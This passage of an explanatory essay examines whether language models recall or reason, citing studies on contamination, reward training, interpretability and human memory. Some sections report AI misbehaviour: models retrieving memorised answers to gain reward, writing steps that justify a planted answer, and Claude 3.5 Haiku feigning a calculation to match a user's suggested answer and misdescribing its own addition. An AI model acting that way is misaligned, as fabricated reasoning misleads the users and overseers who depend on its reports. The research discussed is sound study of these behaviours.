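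Djiré and colleagues looked for a more specific sign of memorisation, a sudden drop in performance. The idea is that recall depends on a precise cue, whereas a more general skill declines gradually as the input changes. They changed the input a little at a time, in ways that a person would ignore, and recorded the largest fall between one level of change and the next. If a model scores 0.90, 0.88, 0.42 and 0.40 as the changes increase, its largest fall is 0.46. Another model that scores 0.90, 0.73, 0.57 and 0.40 ends with the same score but never falls by more than 0.17. In one of their examples, GPT-4o's ability to complete a famous Shakespeare poem dropped abruptly, while its performance on a news article too recent to be in its training data declined slowly.

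They applied the measure to eight open models on 19 sets of programming problems. Two sets that programmers had long suspected of leaking, Defects4J and CVEFixes, showed unexpectedly small drops, and the researchers concluded that the models may be generalising on them. However, a model that does badly on the original problems will also show only a small drop, because its score cannot fall much further. The result therefore weakens the suspicion about these two sets but does not rule it out. It also illustrates that public availability alone is poor evidence that a high score came from memory.

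### Training on checked attempts

The retrieval view is easiest to state for a model that has learned only from human writing, but reasoning models also learn from their own attempts. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) describe this training procedure in *Position*, using DeepSeek-R1 as their example.

1. The model receives a problem whose answer a program can check. Many of these problems are themselves computer-generated.
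2. It writes several attempts, each with intermediate steps followed by an answer.
3. The program checks the answers but not the steps.
4. Training adjusts the parameters to make the attempts with correct answers more probable and the others less so.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several kinds of checker, including programs that compare answers, run code against tests or verify formal proofs. Developers also use trained models as judges, but these are less dependable.

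GRPO, a common training method, compares the score of each attempt with the average for the same problem. If two of eight attempts are correct and a correct answer earns 1 point, the average is 0.25. Before any rescaling, the correct attempts count as +0.75 and the wrong ones as −0.25. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. In 64 attempts, a model that succeeds once in 50 tries has about a 73 per cent chance of at least one success, compared with less than 0.1 per cent for a model that succeeds once in 100,000. The method therefore mostly strengthens what a model can already do occasionally, and the model's starting abilities still come largely from human text.

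*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) describes training a second model to write the steps that could lead from a problem to its known answer. After training on these steps, the original model made substantial progress on problems it had never solved in its own attempts.

Some of the text that models trained in these ways learn from was written by models, so a search of human writing would never find it. A simple check supplies at most one bit of information per attempt, right or wrong, but that bit comes from the rules of mathematics or from running the program, so nobody needs to have written about the problem before. Kambhampati and his co-authors describe the result as compiling the checker's signal into the model's parameters. The retrieval view can accommodate reasoning models, since a model could retrieve pieces of its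 own successful attempts. But this makes the view harder to test, because outsiders know even less about those attempts than about the human part of the corpus.

A checker that looks only at the answer can't tell whether the model worked it out or remembered it. In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) warn that models can exploit this by retrieving an answer to get the reward. They tested 11 open reasoning models, with about 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions that each model normally answered correctly.

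The researchers interfered with recall and reasoning separately. They planted a false memory by training the model further to associate a question with a particular wrong answer. They disturbed the reasoning by adding a misleading remark to the model's intermediate steps, such as a claim that a reliable expert suggested B. Either change could make a model switch to the wrong answer. The effect was stronger when both pointed to the same wrong answer than with either alone. When they pointed to different ones, the model sometimes followed the memory and sometimes the remark. Some models also wrote steps justifying the planted answer, as though they had reached it by reasoning.

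Planted memories had less effect in larger models, in models trained with rewards, and on mathematics and logic questions. They had more effect in models trained to imitate a larger model's written solutions. The study supports the claim that recall and reasoning can both contribute to one answer, but it doesn't show how often a model relies on recall in ordinary use, because the researchers planted the memories. The results with misleading remarks are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues treat a switched answer as proof that the steps influence the answer, yet they treat resistance to the remark as a sign of stronger reasoning, even though a model that ignored its own steps would also resist the remark.

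They also tried making a model forget memorised answers while training it with rewards. Accuracy rose by up to 22.8 per cent on the kinds of question used in training and by up to 5.8 per cent on other kinds. Both gains are relative to the model before this training, so they include any improvement the rewards alone would have produced.

### Problems with no known answer

A model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, but it is hard to be sure that nobody has solved it. Quanta mentions a project in which Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 mathematical problems. The AI could have recalled the rediscovered solutions, since they already existed, but it could have recalled the improvements only if someone had already published them unnoticed.

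A clearer case dates from May 2026, when OpenAI announced that one of its general-purpose reasoning models had solved the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, given a fixed number of points on a plane. The corners of a square with sides of one unit give four such pairs. Pushing the square into a diamond made of two equilateral triangles gives five, the most possible for four points. The open question was how quickly this maximum grows as points are added.

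Quanta Magazine says the model solved the problem in one shot, but doesn't name any mathematicians who checked the proof. When the magazine asked Kambhampati about the result, he didn't dispute it and said, "We are in wondrous times". A proof is easier to verify than most claims about AI, because anyone with the right training can follow it without access to the model. But the public depends mainly on OpenAI for information about how the model found the proof.

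If the proof is correct and new, the model didn't recall the whole answer from its corpus, but it may have recalled every part. Mathematicians build most proofs from known results and familiar techniques, each of which could have appeared in the training data. Ruis and colleagues' study of influential documents suggests that models do something similar on a much smaller scale when they apply methods that many texts explain.

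However, recombination alone is an incomplete explanation, because nearly all combinations are useless. If each step of a 30-step proof could be any of ten familiar moves, there would be 10³⁰ possible sequences. A program that merely chained familiar mathematical statements would have practically no chance of writing a long valid proof. Something has to select the steps that work, which could be a learned sense of which step is promising, a search through many alternatives, or a checker that rejects mistakes.

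Search can produce new results without anything resembling mathematical insight. The computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in the 1990s examined enormous numbers of moves, so nobody needed to store the winning ones in advance. Search becomes far more powerful when an outside checker lets the system discard failures automatically. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus uses Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, so its successes don't show what the model could do without the checker.

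Bubeck rejected the suggestion that OpenAI's proof had needed such help. He told Quanta that the model reasons as a person would, and that people don't use Lean when they reason. If Bubeck is right, Kambhampati's account becomes harder to apply. Kambhampati describes models as stitching together plausible results that something else can then verify, but this model had to produce a valid proof without a checker. He could reply that checking during training had already taught the model which combinations tend to work. The disagreement would then be largely about whether a learned ability to select valid steps counts as retrieval.

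New problems don't rule out shortcuts either. A Santa Fe Institute study by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues found that reasoning models could do well on a set of visual puzzles by using surface features instead of the intended patterns. Such a shortcut might give the right answer to a puzzle, but it is less likely to produce a valid proof, because every step has to follow from the ones before. The model's unedited working could show whether it reached the unit distance proof directly or after many failed attempts, but OpenAI has released only a rewritten summary, which two human experts prepared using another of the company's models.

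## Recall and calculation inside the network

A model generates its written working as it does the rest of its text, and the working may not match the calculation that led to the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as though it had calculated it. The researchers examined the network's internal activity and found that the model had worked backwards from the suggested answer of 4, using the fact that the next step was to multiply by 5.

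Recall and calculation might use separate parts of the network, or the same parts in different ways. Researchers can't tell from a correct sum or a word-for-word quotation which parts produced it, so they change something inside the network and observe what happens to the output.

### Swapping, removing and adding

While a network processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Activations carry information from one layer to the next and, unlike the parameters, change with the prompt.

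To swap activations, researchers run the network on two prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and copy the numbers at one layer and token from one run into the other. If copying the numbers for "Italy" over those for "France" changes the answer from Paris to Rome, those numbers carried the information about the country. If the answer is still Paris, the network was getting that information from somewhere else. Repeating the swap for every layer and token shows where the information travels.

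Researchers can also remove activations or parameters by setting them to zero, and see which abilities suffer. The results are harder to interpret. An ability may fail because the removed part stored something it needs, or because the other parts have never operated without that part. Researchers can instead add a chosen set of numbers to the activations, which pushes the network towards one kind of behaviour without deleting anything.

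### How a model adds 36 and 59

Anthropic researchers traced the sum 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku and found two parallel paths. One estimates the total by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives around 92. The other deals only with last digits. Part of the network responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and favours totals that end in 5. The network combines the two results to produce 95.

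Neither the estimate nor the last digit is enough alone, but if the estimate narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, say 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5. In the school method, 6 and 9 make 15, and the carried 1 raises the tens digit from 8 to 9. The network doesn't need to carry the 1, because the estimate already points to the nineties. A poor estimate could make the answer wrong by ten, giving 85 for example. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method, including the carried 1.

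The last-digit path is a small table, much like the one in Levesque's pamphlet on addition. A complete list of two-digit sums would need 8,100 entries. In the last-digit table, the single entry for 6 and 9 covers 162 of those sums. The estimating path is closer to interpolation in the broad sense, since similar numbers give similar totals. Together the two paths make a general method that relies on stored pieces.

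The tracing technique replaces parts of the network with a simplified copy that is easier to interpret, but the copy misses some of the activity. The technique also takes attention as given, so it can't explain how the network selects the earlier tokens it draws on. The researchers partly made up for these limits by suppressing parts of the real network and checking that the output changed as expected.

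In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics". On this account, many small parts of the network each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and support every answer that fits it. For 36 + 59, one part might support all the answers in the nineties, another all the odd numbers, and a third all the numbers ending in 5. Only 95 gets support from all three. If the third part were missing, 91, 93, 95, 97 and 99 would tie. This method falls between recalling memorised sums and following a single procedure, because each heuristic covers many sums but none of them amounts to addition.

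Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed in 2025 that models add using trigonometry, much as the small grokked network does on its clock of 113 hours. They suggested that a model arranges numbers along a helix, like a spiral staircase, so that a number's position reflects both its size and its place in repeating cycles. On a circle with ten positions, 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180 degrees, where 5 is. On a circle with 100 positions, 36 is at 129.6 degrees and 59 is at 212.4, and their total of 342 degrees is the position of 95. Adding angles is a rule because the same operation works for every pair of numbers.

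The heuristic and trigonometric accounts may partly describe the same thing. A part of the network that responds to totals ending in 5 is active at 5, 15, 25 and so on, and a wave that repeats every ten numbers can peak at the same totals.

Recalling facts can also take several steps. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the Anthropic researchers found a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and also a direct link from Dallas to Austin. The model thus combined two facts and used a learned association at the same time.

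### Twin models

Word-for-word recitation seems the task most likely to have its own mechanism in the network. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) tested this in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* by comparing pairs of nearly identical models. They continued training two copies of a partly trained Pythia model on almost the same text, but one copy also saw a few new passages repeatedly until it could recite them. Any difference between the two copies should therefore be due mainly to those passages.

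The main experiment used twin models with 160 million parameters and covered about 2,000 tokens from 120 memorised passages. The twin that had never seen the passages still predicted about a quarter of these tokens correctly, so general knowledge of language was enough to predict some of the tokens in a memorised passage.

The researchers then copied activations from the trained twin into the untrained one and looked at the remaining tokens. Copying the final layer's activations gave the right next token 85 per cent of the time, which confirmed that the twins were similar enough for swaps to work. Swaps at single layers could produce the next one or two memorised tokens but almost never four, so no single place held the whole passage.

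To find out whether the layers themselves had changed, the researchers compared two kinds of swap. In one, they copied a component's output from the trained twin. In the other, they copied only its input, and the untrained twin's own component did the rest of the work. They calculated

reuse = (success with input copied − baseline) ÷ (success with output copied − baseline),

where the baseline is the success rate when they copied neither. If the three rates were 40, 60 and 10 per cent, reuse would be 30 ÷ 50, or 60 per cent. In most layers it was above 50 per cent. The untrained twin's components could thus often do the same job, although they had learned only from other text. In a few early layers reuse was only about 30 per cent, and these layers probably hold some of the memorised information.

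In another experiment, Huang and colleagues replaced the activations for each token of a prompt with those from random text, and checked whether the model still produced each memorised token. Some tokens didn't depend on the prompt at all. A closing bracket, for instance, depended on the opening bracket earlier in the recited passage. The researchers suggest that a model may memorise only some of the tokens in a passage and predict the others as it would in any text.

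This would also explain why models memorise ordinary text more easily than nonsense. When the researchers shuffled the tokens of the passages, the models usually memorised shorter stretches. Models later in training memorised longer stretches than the same models earlier on, after seeing the passages equally often. A single exposure had little effect. Even in a test with small training batches, which favour memorisation, a model with 6.9 billion parameters could reproduce at most about 12 tokens of a passage it had seen once.

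The twins support the view that recitation depends on general language ability, but they don't rule out that something specific is also stored. The untrained twin failed on three quarters of the tokens, so the trained one must have acquired information about the passages. The swapping results also come from a very small model and mostly concern one token at a time.

Spread-out storage makes a passage hard to delete. Huang and colleagues took another small model, which could complete each test passage for 50 tokens, and applied three published methods for making it forget the passages. After two of the methods, the model still completed 22 per cent of the passages in full when given the original prompts. When the researchers shifted the start or end of the prompt, or replaced words with similar ones, the figure rose to 56 per cent. The third method, which removes individual units of the network,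 held up better against these altered prompts but often left the model repeating itself.

### Removing what few texts use

A later experiment removed most recitation without selecting any passages to forget. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) worked with the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. They looked at curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the parameters move a little in some direction.

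The method depends on averaging curvature over many texts. Suppose one direction in the parameters matters moderately to all of 1,000 passages, with a curvature of 2 for each, so its average is 2. Another direction matters a great deal to a single memorised passage, with a curvature of 50, and not at all to the others, so its average is only 0.05. Directions with a high average therefore tend to matter to many texts, and those with a low average to few.

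The researchers estimated the averages from about 20 million tokens and removed the low-curvature directions from parts of three layers. They had collected passages that the model could recite. It reproduced 99.9 per cent of them exactly before the edit and 3.4 per cent afterwards. For a separate set of famous quotations, the figure fell from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent. The table shows how much of its original performance the model kept on different kinds of task.

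| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Arithmetic did worse than factual recall after the edit, though it should have survived if the edit had separated memory from reasoning. In one example, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Before and after the edit, the model wrote the same steps and correctly found 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse. The edited model also chose the right numbers to add, 20, 80 and 160, but got a total of 220 instead of 260.

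Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised the arithmetic problems themselves, or that it may calculate with parts that are used for little else. The second explanation fits the traced addition well. An entry for numbers ending in 6 and 9 is part of a general method, but the model uses it for few sentences on the web, so its average curvature could be as low as that of a memorised passage. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether models also have a more delicate structure for arithmetic, citing Kantamneni and Tegmark.

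The edit seems to separate parts of the model by how widely the model uses them, which isn't the same as separating recall from calculation. The results for facts support this. Accuracy on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78 per cent. The researchers ranked the facts only roughly by how common they are, using results from a related model.

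The edit also made the model worse at predicting other text, raising perplexity by a fifth, from 19.0 to 22.8. A simpler edit, which ignores curvature and removes the weakest components of a layer, suppressed recitation about equally well in this model, but it was less effective at suppressing quotations in a smaller one. Scores above 100 per cent do not prove that the edited model reasons better. In one example the researchers give of improved logic, the model reaches the right answer, but one of its steps evaluates "False or not True" as true.

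### A direction between two kinds of question

In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) changed the activations rather than the parameters. They used "memorisation" in a looser sense than recitation, to mean relying on remembered facts or familiar problems in a way that fails when a problem changes.

They gave four open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one set of questions that mainly need reasoning and another that mainly need facts. At a chosen layer, they averaged the activations for each set and subtracted one average from the other:

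direction = (average for reasoning questions) − (average for factual questions)

If the averages were (5, 2) and (1, 2), the direction would be (4, 0), so only the first number would distinguish the sets. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. The resulting direction separated the two kinds of question in both English and Chinese, and across subjects.

The separation was gradual. GPT-4o rated each question in a large exam on a scale from pure recall to pure reasoning, and these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the questions' positions along the direction in Llama 3 8B. Programming problems, which need both knowledge and reasoning, fell near the middle.

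Adding the direction to the activations raised Llama 3's accuracy on the exam's reasoning questions from 24.2 to 33.5 per cent, and subtracting it raised accuracy on the factual questions from 41.1 to 48.3 per cent. On the same exam, Gemma 2 9B gained 15.5 points on the reasoning questions and 12.6 on the factual ones. On the four other tests, no model gained more than about 6 points, and one model didn't improve at all in multilingual mathematics.

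These gains don't show that the network can switch between two separate mechanisms. The researchers chose which way to push the activations according to the type of question, and tuned the strength of the push on similar questions. A network might also distinguish the two types of question but use mostly the same parts to answer both. Hong and colleagues report that pushing activations to the expected side raised accuracy from 0 to 21 per cent on 184 questions whose activations seemed to be on the wrong side. But they included only questions that the model had originally got wrong, so changing its answers could not lower the score.

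### Models with a built-in table

If ordinary networks mix recall with calculation, developers can try giving part of the recall to a separate component. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one such component, Engram. It brings back the old n-gram table, but stores vectors instead of counts.

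1. The component takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens of the text so far.
2. A fixed formula turns each of these runs into several row numbers in a very large table.
3. The component fetches the vectors in those rows, which training has adjusted along with the rest of the network.
4. It compares them with the network's current activations and multiplies them by a number between 0 and 1, depending on how well they fit the context.
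5. It adds the result to the activations, and the network continues as usual.

The table needs step 4 because a short run of words can mean different things and unrelated runs sometimes share a row. In the researchers' examples, the component contributes strongly at the end of names and set phrases, such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

The researchers compared two models, each with 26.7 billion parameters and trained on the same 262 billion tokens. Both were mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many alternative blocks and uses only a few of them for each token. One model had 72 blocks per layer. The other had 55 and put the 5.7 billion parameters this saved into Engram's table. Both used about the same amount of computation per token.

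| Test | Main content | Score without the table | Score with the table | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Facts | 19.2 | 19.4 | 0.2 |
| TriviaQA | Facts | 48.8 | 50.7 | 1.9 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 57.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 | 2.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | Science questions | 70.1 | 73.8 | 3.7 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning | 50.9 | 55.9 | 5.0 |

The paper's abstract gives a gain of 3.4 for MMLU, but the scores in its results table differ by 3.0. The two tests of plain factual recall improved less than the reasoning tests, although one might expect a lookup table to help most with facts.

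Cheng and colleagues explain this by pointing out that a network without a table has to use its early layers to work out what a name refers to. They cite earlier work that followed a model as it processed "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the first layers, the activations for "Wales" represented only the country. By the fourth layer they represented a royal title, and by the sixth they represented Diana herself. A table can supply much of this information at once, which leaves more layers for other work. Consistent with this, the activations at layer 5 of the model with the table most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without one. The table also seems to free attention for distant text, since accuracy at finding several items hidden in a long document rose from 84.2 to 97.0 per cent.

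When the researchers switched the table off in the finished model, its scores on factual tests fell to between 29 and 44 per cent of their original level. Its scores on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the prompt, fell only to between 81 and 93 per cent. They warn that some of the damage may come from the disruption itself, because the model had never operated without the table. Even so, the difference between the two kinds of task is large.

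Removing the table ruins factual recall, although adding it hardly improved the scores on facts, probably because the table mostly changed where the model stores facts. The model trained without a table could also recall many of them, but it had to store them in its other parameters and use several layers to retrieve them.

The model predicted best when the table held only a fifth to a quarter of the parameters that are idle for any given token. With a larger share, predictions got worse again because the table took space from the blocks that calculate. A table suits fixed phrases and names, but it can't compute an answer that depends on the whole prompt.

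In *L3*, Tseng and De Sa (2026) tried a simpler lookup that depends only on the current token. Common tokens have up to 512 stored vectors each, while rare ones may have only one. The network adds these vectors together using weights that depend on the context, as attention does with the tokens of a prompt. In the largest comparison, adding two such layers raised the average score on five tests from 55.6 to 57.0. The model with these layers had 7 billion parameters in total and the one without them had 2.6 billion, but both used about the same number for each token. Smaller models with lookup layers also did better than mixture-of-experts models of similar total size.

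Those five tests cover science questions and everyday reasoning, but none isolates factual recall, so the scores are little help in working out how the model divides its work between facts and reasoning. The activations are more informative. The model's provisional prediction moved sharply towards its final one right after each lookup layer, whereas in the ordinary model it changed gradually. Tseng and De Sa conclude that the layers store results the network would otherwise have to recompute. The earlier of the two layers tended to put most of the weight on a few stored vectors, much like a lookup, while the later one blended more of them.

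## Difference in degree or in kind

Networks use stored entries when they calculate and general knowledge when they recite, so their parts don't divide neatly into memory and reasoning. This could be taken to mean that the two don't differ in kind and that generalisation is only loose recall. Two arguments lead to the same conclusion without relying on the details of any particular network.

### The argument from a continuous dial

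In kernel smoothing, a very narrow kernel replays the nearest stored case, and widening the kernel gradually blends in more cases.

1. A smoother that replays one stored case is recalling it.
2. Widening the kernel very slightly never turns recall into something else.
3. Enough slight changes lead from replay to a broad blend.
4. A broad blend is therefore recall too.
5. Language models answer new prompts by blending what they took from many texts.
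6. Their answers to new prompts are therefore recall.

The second step has the same form as the ancient paradox of the heap. If removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into something else, then a single grain is still a heap. But noon differs from midnight even though nobody can name the second at which day becomes night. The argument also works in reverse. If a broad blend counts as generalisation, and narrowing the kernel slightly never changes that, then replaying a stored sentence is also generalisation.

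For some systems the second step is false, because a smooth change in a setting can produce a sudden change in behaviour. One example is the associative memory described earlier, which stores the numbers 0 and 1 and repeatedly moves to a weighted average of the two. If its Gaussian kernel has a width below 0.5, its final state depends on which number it starts nearer to. At a width of 0.45, for example, it settles at 0.15 if it starts nearer to 0 and at 0.85 if it starts nearer to 1. At any width of 0.5 or more, the two memories merge into one, and it ends at 0.5 wherever it starts.

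The fifth step needs evidence for each task. Changing a smoother's width does not turn it into a program that squares numbers. So even if smoothing at every width were recall, a model that had learned the rule for squaring would not be an example of such smoothing.

Wang and colleagues recorded a gradual change of this sort during training, in a second experiment with an artificial language. The language had 60 tokens, ten in each of six categories. Every string contained one token from each of the categories A to E, in that order, with one token from category U at the beginning or the end. The grammar allows 2 × 10⁶ strings. A model that had learned the grammar perfectly but had memorised no particular string would need log₂(2 × 10⁶), or about 20.9 bits, to encode each one.

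The researchers trained small models on half of the possible strings of the letters A to E. At first, the number of bits needed to encode seen and unseen strings fell together towards 20.9. In the largest model, the number later dropped below 20.9 for seen strings and rose again for unseen ones. By the end of training, it gave almost every seen string it was tested on a higher probability than the unseen ones.

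Wang and colleagues describe the boundary between generalisation and memorisation as gradual, and their results show no single step at which one replaced the other. The distinction still has an exact meaning, because knowing the grammar alone can't bring the average for seen strings below 20.9 bits. The models had trained on the same strings more than a hundred times, so the experiment gives little evidence of when such a change would occur in a large language model.

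### The argument from a finite source

The other argument starts from the training data.

1. Everything a language model has learned comes from a finite body of human text.
2. That text therefore fixes everything the model can say.
3. Whatever a text fixes is already in the text.
4. A language model can therefore only give the text back, whole or in pieces.

The first premise isn't quite true of reasoning models, which also learn from their own attempts, as graded by a checker. But a defender of the argument could count those attempts as part of the source, which would still be finite.

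The second step has a more serious problem. A set of examples doesn't determine the answer to a new case. The squares of 45, 47 and 49 fit the formula x², but they also fit

x² + (x − 45)(x − 47)(x − 49),

which gives 2119 for 46 instead of 2116. Infinitely many other formulas fit too. If a network answers 2116, something besides the examples must have favoured that answer, such as the network's design or the way training adjusts it.

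The third step uses "in the text" in two senses. Euclid's axioms determine the sum of the angles in a triangle but don't state it, so somebody had to prove it. The rules of chess determine whether White can always win with perfect play, yet nobody knows the answer. The answer is in the rules in the sense that a powerful enough reasoner could work it out from them, but not in the everyday sense that people can learn it by reading them. The third step is plausible only in the first sense, but the conclusion that a model merely gives text back depends on the everyday one.

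This objection shows that new results can come from a finite source, but not that a model produces any. OpenAI's proof about unit distances would be relevant evidence on that point if it is correct and new. The argument from a finite source is roughly right for isolated facts, which can't be inferred from other text.

The argument would also apply to people, whose experience is finite too. In *Syntax and the failure of analogical generalisation*, the linguist David Adger points out that children learning English don't hear more than two possessors before a noun, as in "my neighbour's cat's tail". Yet adults understand "My neighbour's friend's mother's cat's tail got hurt", and know that the chain has no fixed limit. If the third step were sound, these adults would only be repeating what they heard as children.

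The argument relies on the source being finite, but a person's lifetime of sights and sounds is finite as well. Learning only from descriptions of the world, rather than from the world itself as people do, may limit what a model can know, but that difference doesn't support the argument.

Another response is to accept that models copy but deny that copying is trivial. Millière and Buckner note that many philosophers in the empiricist tradition of David Hume have thought that sufficiently flexible copying of abstract patterns from experience could be the basis of creativity and rational decisions. On this view, a model could draw entirely on human text and still do more than repeat it.

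### Four tests

These arguments fail, but that doesn't prove that generalisation differs in kind from recall. If it does, the two should differ in what a system has to store and in where it succeeds and fails. Four questions test for these differences.

1. Dependence: would the system lose the reply if one particular passage had been missing from its store or training data?
2. Storage: does the system have to store more for each further case it handles?
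3. Reach: does it succeed on an unlimited range of new cases?
4. Errors: do mistakes become more likely with distance from known cases, or do they follow a faulty rule?

A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger is following a faulty rule. For 52 − 38, the pupil answers 26 instead of 14, because 5 − 3 is 2 and 8 − 2 is 6. The pupil makes the same mistake in every subtraction that requires borrowing, even after seeing a very similar problem solved correctly. A system that copies the nearest known answer makes a different kind of mistake, such as giving 2025, the square of 45, as the square of 46.

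The table applies the tests to six systems. The addition row refers to the two-digit sums that researchers traced inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the last row to a network that has grokked addition on a clock with 113 hours.

| System | Depends on one passage? | Storage grows with each case? | Unlimited new cases? | Pattern of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Yes | Yes | No | Fails on anything not stored |
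| Chatbot that gives the nearest stored reply | Yes | Yes, but one entry can serve many wordings | No | Distance |
| Kernel smoother | With a narrow kernel | Yes, for new kinds of case | No | Distance |
| Language model reciting a novel | Yes, counting all copies as one | Yes | No | Distance from the original wording |
| Language model adding two numbers | Probably not | No, each entry covers many sums | Not shown | Probably a faulty step, such as an answer wrong by ten |
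| Grokked network | No | Much more slowly than the number of sums | No, but it covers its whole clock | Too few errors to tell |

The first four systems count mostly as recall and the last two mostly as rule use. A language model appears in both groups, so the difference is between ways of producing a reply, and a single model can use more than one.

Dependence is the least reliable test on its own. For the kernel smoother, its result varies with how many close neighbours each prompt has. The test can also misclassify the use of a rule as recall. Someone who learned long division from a single page couldn't divide without having read it, but can now divide any two numbers.

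The grokked network is a standard example of rule learning, but it fails the test of reach because its clock has only 12,769 sums. A complete lookup table would get the same sums right, so success on a task this small can't distinguish a rule from a table. Storage can distinguish them, because for a clock with n hours, a lookup table needs n² entries, while the method that adds angles needs one sine and one cosine for each hour, or 2n numbers.

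| Hours on the clock | Entries in a lookup table | Sines and cosines |
|---|---|---|
| 113 | 12,769 | 226 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 20,000 |

Both stores grow, so even here the difference could be called one of degree. But the lookup table needs a new entry for every sum, while the other method reuses the same entries in different combinations. A network has a fixed number of parameters, so the relevant quantity is how complicated their settings are. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, cite measurements in which this complexity rose while networks memorised their examples and fell as they began to generalise. They treat the discovery of a principle that connects many memorised facts as a form of understanding, though one very unlike a person's.

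The program that squares any number by blending the squares of 45, 47 and 49 is a harder case. It passes the tests of storage and reach, but it also depends on each of its three entries. Changing the stored square of 47 from 2209 to 2210 makes the answer for 46 wrong by 0.75 and the answer for 1,000 wrong by about 227,000. The errors grow with distance from the stored cases, but they also follow exactly from applying a rule to a wrong entry. The program is probably best described as using a rule that takes stored cases as its input.

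Any test that refers to distance must state how to measure it. In *Does generalization in infant learning implicate abstract algebra-like rules?*, James McClelland and David Plaut defend neural networks against the objection that they can generalise only to inputs that resemble their training examples. They accept that a new input must activate some of the same units as earlier ones if a network is to benefit from experience. But this overlap can arise in the network's internal representation, even if it isn't present in the input.

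Researchers who choose the measure of distance after seeing the mistakes could make almost any pattern fit. A fair count of storage has to include the measure as well as the stored answers, since a learned measure may contribute more to the results than those answers do.

### Reconstruction and examples in human memory

People recall loosely too. Someone who retells a film after a year usually keeps the plot and fills some gaps with what probably happened. Psychologists call this reconstructive recall. *How are exemplar representations transformed by encoding, retrieval, and explicit knowledge?* (2020), a commentary on language learning, suggests that retrieval may itself form abstractions, since reconstruction distorts the stored examples. If so, human recall involves some generalisation. GPT-4.1 did something similar when it continued *A Game of Thrones* with the right characters and events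 in new sentences.

Exemplar theories go further and explain general knowledge by memories of particular cases. On these theories, a person has no definition of a bird and decides whether an animal is one by comparing it with remembered birds. In *Exemplars in Disguise*, Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026) give the example of a robin, which seems more bird-like than a chicken because it resembles more of the remembered birds. This is close to kernel smoothing, with memories in place of the stored contexts. Linguists have applied the same idea to units of every size. According to *A learning perspective on the emergence of abstractions* (2020), a stored example may be as short as a vowel or as long as a poem.

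In 1958 Jean Berko found that children could give the plural of an invented word, "wug", as "wugs". Many linguists take this as evidence for an abstract rule that adds an ending to a noun. But a child could also reach "wugs" by analogy with "bugs" and "rugs". As with language models, a correct answer to one new case doesn't show which process produced it.

The psychologist Ben Ambridge (2019), in *Against stored abstractions*, proposed that children store no separate abstractions. He argued that they produce and understand new forms by analogy across many stored examples, weighting each example by its similarity to the new case for the task at hand.

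- Proposed abstractions don't draw the right boundaries. A definition of "table" has to include pool tables and tables of data but exclude chairs. A rule for the past tense has to allow "netted" and "bet" but exclude "setted".
- People remember details that an abstraction would discard. They do better with runs of words that they have often heard, for instance, and prefer new past-tense forms that resemble existing ones.

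These reasons count more against simple rules with sharp boundaries than against abstraction in general. A network could learn a graded category that has no short definition and still apply it to new cases.

### Replies to the exemplar account

Adger replied that analogy between the surface forms of sentences makes wrong predictions. "Anson kept the picture in the shed" can mean that he stored the picture in the shed or that he held on to the picture that was in the shed. A learner can see how to turn a statement into a question from pairs such as "Jill liked the picture" and "Which picture did Jill like?" By analogy, "Which shed did Anson keep the picture in?" should also have two meanings, but it can only be about where he stored the picture.

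Adger explains this by the structure of the sentence. In the second meaning, "in the shed" is part of the phrase "the picture in the shed", and English doesn't allow a question about something inside such a phrase. A learner has to distinguish two structures that consist of the same words. The chain of possessors needs structure too, because each step puts one noun phrase inside another.

His examples are strong evidence against analogy that uses only the surface of sentences. They are weaker evidence against a system that learns its own measure of similarity, since that measure could represent their structure. But it would then contain the kind of abstraction Ambridge wanted to avoid.

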